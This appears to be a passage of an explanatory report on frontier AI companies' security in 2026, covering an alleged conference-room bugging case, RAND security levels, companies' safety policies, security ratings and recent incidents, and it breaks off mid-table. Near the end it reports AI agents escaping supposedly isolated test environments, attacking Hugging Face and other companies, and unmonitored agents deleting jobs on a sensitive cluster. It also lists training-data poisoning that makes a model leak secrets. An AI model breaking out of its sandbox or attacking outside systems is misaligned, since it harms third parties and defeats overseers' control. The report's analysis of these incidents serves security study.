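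Prosecutors have made further allegations:

- Alfozan used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.
- Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting for a new AI venture.
- Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

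Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of the hearing, lists only one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Nobody has charged Alfozan with espionage or theft of trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The two sides dispute the Saudi connection. Prosecutors point to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports the defence's reply that Alfozan bought them more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a family stay during paternity leave. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according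 to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't finished. They have since asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December.

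If the allegations are true, the case is better evidence about monitoring and room controls than about vetting. OpenAI found the device within days of its installation and could trace it, because it had camera footage and records of what employees had asked the AI tool. But there is no sign that anyone acted on those records before the discovery, even though they already existed. Somebody also got into an executive room without permission, which a lock should have prevented.

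A background check would probably have found nothing. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, been a permanent resident since 2020, and worked in the Bay Area for about a decade. Any plan may have formed after Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. A rule requiring employees to report approaches from foreign officials might have revealed the alleged contacts, but only if Alfozan had obeyed it. Nobody can tell from the one device found behind a television how many others remain hidden.

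### Why people matter more for ideas than for weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI found the device. They list 44 methods of attack. They carried 38 over from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation;
- learning them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
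- hiding a camera or microphone inside it;
- reading over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

Five of the six methods need little or no hacking. They are of little direct use for stealing weights, which a company can keep on servers and off laptops, but they are suited to stealing ideas that a person can overhear or remember.

RAND consulted 20 experts, who considered human intelligence (using people to obtain secrets) the most important threat. They judged that even the weakest class of attacker could feasibly use social engineering or former employees. These are judgements rather than counts of real thefts, and three of the experts specialised in this kind of attack. Still, their conclusion is plausible because ideas spread through people, and ordinary hiring may spread more of them than espionage does.

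The study has its own five levels for protecting insights. They match the five classes of attacker and build on the levels for weights. The table lists some of the measures that concern staff.

| Level | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | It adds almost nothing to the basic measures for weights. |
| 2 | Staff get security training and share sensitive research only with teams that need it. Departing employees go through a set exit procedure. |
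| 3 | The company screens new employees, monitors behaviour, and sets up formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements. |
| 4 | Two people must be present for access to the most sensitive insights. Staff report relationships, follow strict travel rules, and take compulsory holidays so that a stand-in may notice anything odd. |
| 5 | Staff need a government clearance or something equivalent. They can't work on insights remotely, and some may have to live on site. |

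Level 2 security costs little, and RAND thinks many companies may already have it. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, so they don't count as lighter measures.

A company can choose different security levels for different assets. RAND suggests that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it considers the weights the likelier target. Most researchers could then keep talking to each other, but the company would have to accept that a competent criminal gang, and certainly a state, could probably learn many of its methods.

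### How far can vetting go?

American law limits how private employers can screen and restrict their staff. An employer generally can't reject people because of their national origin. Most also can't prefer citizens to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company needs an applicant's written consent before ordering a background check from an outside firm, and it has to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which intelligence agencies rely on. In California, where most of these companies are based, a contract can't stop an employee from leaving to join a competitor, and the law restricts employers' control over political activity outside work.

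Some of RAND's stricter measures, such as reviewing employees' social media and asking about their relationships, would need careful legal work. A company could get more freedom to use them through a government contract that requires clearances, but only for the jobs the contract covers.

Even if the law allowed a company to hire only citizens, doing so would exclude much of the field. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A company that rejected everyone with family in a rival country would lose many excellent researchers to competitors, including some companies in that country.

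Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty. A citizens-only rule would not have excluded Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who managed media partnerships at Twitter. A jury found that Abouammo had taken bribes to pass users' private data to Saudi officials, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. Alfozan was, according to the defence, weeks away from becoming a citizen, so the rule would have delayed Alfozan's hiring by little more than a year.

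Nationality is relevant because a government can threaten an employee's relatives who live within its reach. But that makes the employee a possible victim as well as a risk. An engineer who expects suspicion will probably hide a threat from the security team, which is bad for both the engineer and the company. A company does better if it promises in advance to help employees who report pressure, and keeps that promise.

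Monitoring can damage trust in a similar way. Employees who think the company reads their messages may stop discussing problems in writing, including security problems. RAND's second level includes protection for whistleblowers, and a company that watches its staff closely needs that protection more than others do. The company can also tell staff what it records and who may see it, and monitor executives by the same rules. Researchers with several job offers are more likely to accept monitoring that covers everyone and visibly protects something valuable.

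## What security have companies promised, and have the promises held?

Leading AI companies promise in their published safety policies to protect models better as they become more dangerous. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if its protections fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in 2026, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now treat strong security against states as something the whole industry should adopt together.

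### What the policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies that have included the protection of model weights in their safety policies. Under most of these policies, the company tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and applies stronger protection if it does. The companies differ much more in which attackers they aim to stop.

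| Company and version | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, or AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | The company plans to keep at least its 2025 standard, which leaves out targeted attacks by states and many insiders. It recommends SL4 for the industry. |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, or AI that speeds up or automates AI research | For misuse, it aims to stop insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It recommends SL3 if AI speeds up research and SL4 if AI automates it. |
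| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | It names no class of attacker and no RAND level. |
| Meta, 2025 | "High" or "Critical" risk of catastrophic misuse | It promises protection against hacking and exfiltration, but at the critical level only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. |
| xAI, 2025 | None, since one standard covers its models | It aims to stop motivated attackers who are not states. |

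Meta and xAI may have revised their policies since 2025. OpenAI has said it is revising its own. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was writing a new version. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

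In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model with critical abilities until it had worked out what protection would be adequate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and tightened network access and permissions. This was an expensive step in the spirit of the promise, but pausing one run is less than halting development.

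None of the five policies gives an outsider a full list of measures to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists general practices such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives more detailed examples for its lowest level, SL2+, including dedicated insider-risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a review of training data for signs of tampering. But the company writes that the measures "may include" these, and that it has adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not their specific measures. It could therefore describe its security as SL3 without using any particular control on RAND's list.

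Outside checks are also limited. Google tests its own infrastructure for weaknesses. A GovAI researcher complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company doesn't explain who can block a deployment or when it would bring in outside experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and was the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk. The study scored only written policies, so a company with good security and a vague policy would do badly.

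Anthropic now has the most developed system of review. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must read the full version and comment publicly. The reviewer can judge Anthropic's reasoning about security, but the policy doesn't require the reviewer to test whether a thief could get in.

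### Anthropic's early promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Two months later, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 was meant to make it unlikely that attackers other than states could steal model weights, and expensive for states to do so.

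In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it replaced many specific requirements for ASL-3 with descriptions of the result it wanted. It published its planned measures separately and described them as non-binding. According to Anthropic (2026), which keeps a history of the policy's changes, the plans included:

- temporary access to weights, which a colleague has to approve and the employee has to confirm with a hardware key;
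- a rule that only approved software can run on employees' computers;
- fake model weights as traps for intruders;
- regular sweeps of offices for hidden listening devices.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also expected ASL-3 security to require about 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. This was a forecast, so Anthropic could meet the standard with fewer people without breaking a promise. The 2026 policy contains no such figure.

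In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another commitment, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said it did so because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That is probably true, but the old rule had also forced the company to decide the next level's requirements before it had a model at that level to sell.

### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

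Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote on which insiders the standard excluded. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign agency. The new footnote excluded every state-compromised insider and every sophisticated one.

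Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, which makes the word misleading. It applied to anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, including an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. The standard still covered employees without such access, but they would find it much harder to steal the weights.

Anthropic called this a minor revision for two reasons. It had introduced ASL-3 mainly because of biological and chemical weapons, and it thought that danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

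The first argument is reasonable as long as jailbreaks are easier than theft. It weakens as the company gets better at blocking jailbreaks, which is the other half of ASL-3. The second argument addresses only the number of possible thieves, not the number of people who could use what they steal. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a copy without safeguards. Even if each employee is very unlikely to try, the risk adds up across a few hundred of them.

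Anthropic had controls on insiders when ASL-3 took effect, including two-person approval for access to model weights. So it hadn't abandoned its promise to the White House, which only required it to invest in such protection. But it met its own ASL-3 standard on time partly by loosening the standard in the last days before the deadline.

### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its protections were inadequate. The version now in force (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks every leading company should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

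Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company may lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite made little difference to existing protections, since Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3, but it mattered for the next level. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that automate AI research, but its own plans for these models don't promise to reach SL4. For the models that could help develop biological weapons, it plans to keep ASL-3 protections and apply them to more uses. For the models that automate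 AI research, its plan includes the experimental security projects in its roadmap and a system that logs and analyses all important AI development work.

Anthropic reached the second threshold within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and the general speed of its progress rather than on what its current models had shown. It didn't think that its newest released model met the threshold, but was uncertain. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

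Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which the company described as protection against theft by states. The new policy defines the acceleration a little differently, so the old threshold might not have applied on the same day, but it would soon have forced Anthropic to choose between much stronger security and a pause. The new policy lets Anthropic continue with security that reviewers place at or just below SL3, at least one level below what the company recommends.

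Some people at Anthropic dispute that the old promise was that firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Employees, customers and governments could rely on that impression when deciding how much to trust the company.

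GovAI thinks, on balance, that a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave commitments in place that it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it soon delayed a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a release in November because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for a more capable model. The company also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue without a rule forcing it to. But the company was worried about misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model, so the delay gives outsiders little evidence about whether it would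 wait for better protection against thieves.

### Google DeepMind weighs security against innovation

Google DeepMind is unusually open about sometimes recommending less security because more would slow its work. In February 2025, it said it wanted to balance reducing risks against "access and innovation" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its 2026 framework applies this reasoning to each dangerous ability separately.

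| Ability | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | SL2+ | The groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. |
| Help with major cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and society's ability to adapt make higher security, with its costs to innovation, unnecessary. |
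| Mass manipulation | SL2+ | The harm develops slowly enough for society to respond. |
| Faster AI research | SL3 | A stolen model could have lasting effects, but the weights alone are worth less without the company's other systems. |
| Fully automated AI research | SL4 | A thief could quickly build something much more dangerous, so exceptional security is worth "substantial innovation costs". |

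Weighing costs like this is sensible in principle, and would be consistent with the Gordon–Loeb model if the company counted everyone's losses. The table also makes the company's judgements easy to criticise. For example, in its reasoning about weapons, the company assumes that whoever steals the model will also be the one to use it. But a capable criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them to a terrorist group that could not have stolen them itself.

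The argument about cyberattacks depends on defenders adapting in time. Hospitals and small water companies may need months to do so, while an attacker can use a stolen model on the first day. Google DeepMind also doesn't estimate how many weeks of delay SL3 would cause or how much harm it would prevent, so nobody outside the company can check whether it made the right tradeoff.

Google DeepMind's security levels are recommendations, and the company can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because that security matches what others apply to similar models. It says that SL4 for automated research "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". More generally, it considers its recommended levels "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

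### Is security useless if others don't follow?

Google DeepMind's claim is partly right. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing from each, independently of the others. The state needs only one model, so the table shows its chance of stealing at least one as more companies make theft impossible.

| Companies that are secure | Chance that the state gets a model | Reduction due to the latest company |
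|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | |
| 1 | 76% | 7 points |
| 2 | 66% | 10 points |
| 3 | 51% | 15 points |
| 4 | 30% | 21 points |
| 5 | 0% | 30 points |

The first company to act achieves less than a quarter of the reduction that the last one does, although both give up the same amount. If each company is willing to act only for a reduction of at least 15 points, none will go first, but the third would join if two others had already acted. If all five acted, they would get an average of 17 points each, and each would still give up the same amount. This is the assurance game again, and promising to act if others do is a natural response.

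But a 7-point reduction still has some value, and the example assumes that the models are equally good. If one company is six months ahead, a thief who wants the best model has to steal it from that company, so its security is valuable whatever its rivals do. The leader also has the most time to spare for security. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest for the leader, which is also the company most likely to make that argument.

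### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's conditional promises are more detailed than those of the other companies. Its two promises to delay apply only to models that have passed the threshold for automated research. A third, weaker promise applies when any rival's protection is significantly better than its own.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads. | It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. |
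| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. | It will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary. |
| One rival has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay. |
| Rivals are close behind, and at least one has weak protection. | It makes no specific promise to delay. |

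Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from what the list leaves out. It is also the most likely one in a close race. The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

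OpenAI's condition works in the other direction, since it lets the company relax an existing rule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided the overall risk doesn't increase. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against each other's could all weaken their standards over time. This could happen even if each company truthfully claimed to be no worse than its rivals.

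The best argument for conditional promises is that companies might keep them. A company that promises to stop even if its rivals continue faces the greatest temptation to break its word just when stopping would matter most, because that is when its models are most valuable. If it instead promises to stop only when its rivals do, it gives up much less, and its rivals learn that their own restraint won't put them at a disadvantage.

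The objection to such a promise is that every company can keep it by doing nothing. Anthropic can wait for Google, Google can wait for the whole field, and each can truthfully say that the others haven't acted. To prevent this, the companies would need to agree on a date, what counts as proof, and who checks it. Their policies contain none of these. Anthropic relies on its own best efforts to judge its competitors' security, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain how it would know that the field had adopted SL4.

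A company that waits for its rivals to agree to SL4 security before it starts building its own will still be years from having it when they do. A promise that depends on rivals agreeing is therefore credible only if the company prepares without waiting for them. Anthropic's security experiments are a step in this direction, but the company has already postponed parts of them in favour of more urgent work.

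Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that a good example can get other companies to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices had made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial pressure in the opposite direction is very real.

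This could work well for practices that applicants admire, such as publishing safety research. It seems less likely to work for strong security, which applicants can't easily see and which would slow their daily work. A researcher with two job offers may well prefer the company with fewer security restrictions. Large customers might be a better source of pressure, since a bank or a government department has its own reasons to want a supplier that spies can't break into.

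### Does Nevo's criticism still apply?

In 2025 Nevo argued that the companies' published security commitments were far too weak for the dangers the companies themselves described. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI expected that its models might make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely, but in Nevo's view it had not committed to any concrete security measures.

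Google DeepMind has since addressed part of this with SL2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the two gaps Nevo identified. SL2+ still doesn't cover attacks by states, even for a model that could help kill large numbers of people, and the company reserves the right to accept less security.

The criticism of OpenAI was slightly too harsh, because the 2025 framework did mention outside audits and other general practices. But Nevo was right that it set no benchmark. An auditor who finds "layered defences" can't tell from the framework whether they should stop a lone hacker or an intelligence agency. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published after the 2025 revision, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards against misuse, saying it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI could supply the missing security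 benchmark in its new version with one sentence naming the attackers it intends to keep out.

Anthropic, which Nevo didn't single out, has moved further from the standard Nevo wanted. Its 2025 rules would have required protection against attacks by states once AI research sped up dramatically. By 2026 that requirement had become a recommendation, and AI research has now sped up that much without the protection in place.

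## How well protected are the leading companies in late 2026?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs but not states. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

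### How reliable are the ratings?

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Retellings such as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) and Georgakopoulos's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) draw on the same article, so they don't make the ratings any more certain.

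A reviewer without inside access can rate a company too low by not seeing a control it keeps secret, or too high by not seeing a forgotten, outdated server. But it is easier to show from outside that a company falls short of a level than that it reaches one, because one important gap is enough to fail. The claim that both companies are below SL4 is therefore much more reliable than any claim about whether they are at SL3 or slightly under it.

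Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since looked into how both companies protect themselves, was a little harsher than the two unnamed people, telling the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully" at SL3. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says they still need isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, and accepts that these measures could slow model development.

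Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies' security spending didn't match the dangers they describe. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The companies don't publish their security budgets, which makes her comparison harder to check. Both women come from national security, where people tend to rate state attackers more highly than other security experts do.

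The ratings cover only model weights, and the companies now hold other secrets that a state would want. In the same week, according to Faisal, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. American officials saw no immediate or widespread danger, as ynet reports, but foreign governments already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A mathematical discovery may fit into a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of two terabytes of weights for weeks wouldn't delay its theft at all. A company could therefore reach SL3 for its weights and still suffer an equally damaging theft.

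### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, explains that the company designed its ASL-3 protections against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that use a new chain of zero-days, meaning several unknown flaws exploited one after another. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

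Anthropic's admission about its own security is strong evidence, because it doesn't help the company sell anything. Its statement about its rivals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their networks and its own weakness looks less bad if they share it.

Anthropic's own statements are also consistent with a rating just below SL3. RAND's SL3 covers an employee with real access who turns against the company, but Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded such employees. If the standard still excludes them, a company that met only that standard would fall short of SL3. Anthropic may exceed its standard in practice, since some of its controls also hinder an employee acting alone.

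The report lists ten controls on the weights. They hinder a thief at different stages.

| Stage of a theft | Controls that get in the way |
|---|---|
| Logging in under a stolen identity | Staff need a hardware key and an authorised device. The network rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. |
| Running malicious software and reaching other machines | Only approved programs can run. The network consists of separate segments. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. |
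| Opening and copying the weights | A second person must approve access. Rules restrict where cloud storage may hold files. A limit slows outgoing data. |
| Staying unnoticed throughout | Central monitoring looks for unusual behaviour. |

A gang that buys an engineer's password can do little without the engineer's hardware key and authorised laptop. If it takes over the laptop, its hacking tools won't run there, and one of the engineer's colleagues must still approve access to the weights.

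A state with several zero-days can skip some of these steps, because a flaw in the software that enforces a rule lets an attacker ignore the rule. If the flaw is in the program that checks approvals, for example, the attacker doesn't need a colleague's approval. An employee with the right permissions has passed the first two stages before the theft begins. The list can therefore be respectable and still leave both attackers out of scope.

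A state can sometimes break in without new zero-days, by using a stolen login or a flaw that the company was slow to repair, as a criminal would. The ten controls should help against that kind of operation, and Anthropic's exclusion, read literally, doesn't cover it. So a company can be "vulnerable to states" and still stop some of their attempts. It may well stop the simpler ones, and an intelligence agency that has to use its best tools can use them against fewer targets.

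Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of its report and didn't identify the six. This is sensible, since the caveats would help a thief, but it means readers can't tell which controls have weaknesses. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board may request an outside review of the report, but it had not done so when the blogger thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's separate review was about the risks of automated research.

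Anthropic expects security to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven, which gives attackers more places to try. It also thinks AI models are improving faster than defences, so each new generation helps attackers more than defenders.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was a large step forward in hacking ability and limited it to invited users. It then released Fable 5 to the public. According to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights and differ only in Anthropic's filters. A customer of Fable 5 can't easily get past those filters, but a thief who copied its weights would have Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore protects the public only while nobody steals the weights of Fable 5, which have to be on the machines that serve customers.

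### Other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published anything as specific about which attackers they can't stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, points out that OpenAI's policy accepts that a model used only inside the company may need more security than a released one. The newsletter calls for such internal models to have, at minimum, security that could defeat attackers of RAND's fourth class or higher, which is at least one level above the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

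The December reports don't rate Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, but that doesn't mean these companies are well protected. Google might be better protected than the two companies in the headlines, because it runs its own data centres and had a large security organisation long before it sold AI models. Anthropic's openness puts it at a disadvantage in press coverage, because journalists can quote the weaknesses it publishes but not those its competitors keep to themselves.

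Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so those weights don't need protection from theft after release. The developers still have to protect unreleased models, training methods and customer data, and they don't seem to have published any equivalent statement about security against states.

Free models also reduce the value of stealing some American ones. In the opinion of ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is as capable as Mythos 5 at hacking. If that is right, a thief who wanted a hacking tool would have little reason to spend millions on stealing Mythos 5 from Anthropic. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is more capable than anything available for download. Anthropic may have had such a model in July, known only as Model 2, which thezvi reports was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended for internal use only. A company with limited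 security staff should probably worry most about protecting such models.

### Outsiders who got in

Three people from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them.

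A break-in like this doesn't by itself contradict a rating near SL3. RAND rates the protection of weights, and a company can defend those well even if its payroll software is insecure. If the business systems are on a separate network segment, as they should be, an intruder there has no route to the machines that hold the weights and would have to start a second break-in. In that case, evidence that someone could read salary records would reveal little about the security of the weights.

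A break-in to business systems can be the first stage of a theft even if it exposes no weights. Internal messages can reveal who works on which model, who approves access and how the help desk identifies callers. Salary records show which employees earn least. A spy could use this information to bribe an engineer or impersonate one.

The size of Hacktron's team is more worrying, because three people with AI models may be able to do the work of the ten professionals in RAND's definition of SL3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, found that AI lets attackers move faster and attack more targets with fewer resources. Anthropic found malicious activity only on models weaker than Fable and Mythos.

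The intruders at Anthropic were people who already had some access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't get any customer data or the model's weights, which would have let them keep using the model indefinitely.

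### Would anyone know about a theft?

The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The December 2026 reports still treat the theft of a leading model as something that might happen. Such a theft is hard to notice, because the owner keeps the original and a spy agency can run its copy in secret, giving nobody a reason to look for it.

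The absence of reported thefts is decent evidence that no criminal gang has sold a leading model, but very poor evidence about spies. A gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, so the public would be more likely to learn of the theft. Some invented percentages illustrate this difference. If someone starts with a 30% estimate that an intelligence agency copied a leading model during the past year, and the public would have learned of such a theft by now in only one case out of ten, the absence of news should lower the estimate to 28%. If the public would have learned of a gang's theft in eight cases out of ten, the same absence of news should lower a 30% estimate to 8%.

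States are certainly interested in the leading AI companies. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, told the Financial Times that governments target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from fear of espionage, but recent prosecutions of insiders also suggest that states target these companies.

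The companies' record of noticing trouble on their own systems is not encouraging. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that models had left supposedly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Reuters reported in July that the victims included Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as well as three companies that Claude models breached.

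OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, although more than 700 of them took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest of its own incidents, which happened in April, as the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out in a letter to the company. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident.

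Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' unintended internet access to a wrong setting in another company's test environment. According to thezvi, the models had this access 141,006 times before anyone noticed.

Two smaller incidents followed the same pattern. Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from an outsider's tip. It discovered a group of unmonitored AI agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources only because one of them deleted many jobs. If that agent had only read files, the company might never have found out. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but that its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of its sensitive clusters.

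None of these incidents was a theft of weights, and companies probably watch weights more closely than test traffic. Two terabytes leaving the network should also be easier to notice than an agent visiting a website. But the incidents show that unusual activity at these companies can go on for weeks before anyone notices. At the outgoing limit of one megabyte per second in RAND's example, a thief would need 23 days to copy the whole model, so a company that took three months to notice would be too late to stop the theft.

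### Copying abilities without stealing weights

A rival AI company may not need to break in if it can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Distillation has different requirements from a break-in and produces different results.

| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
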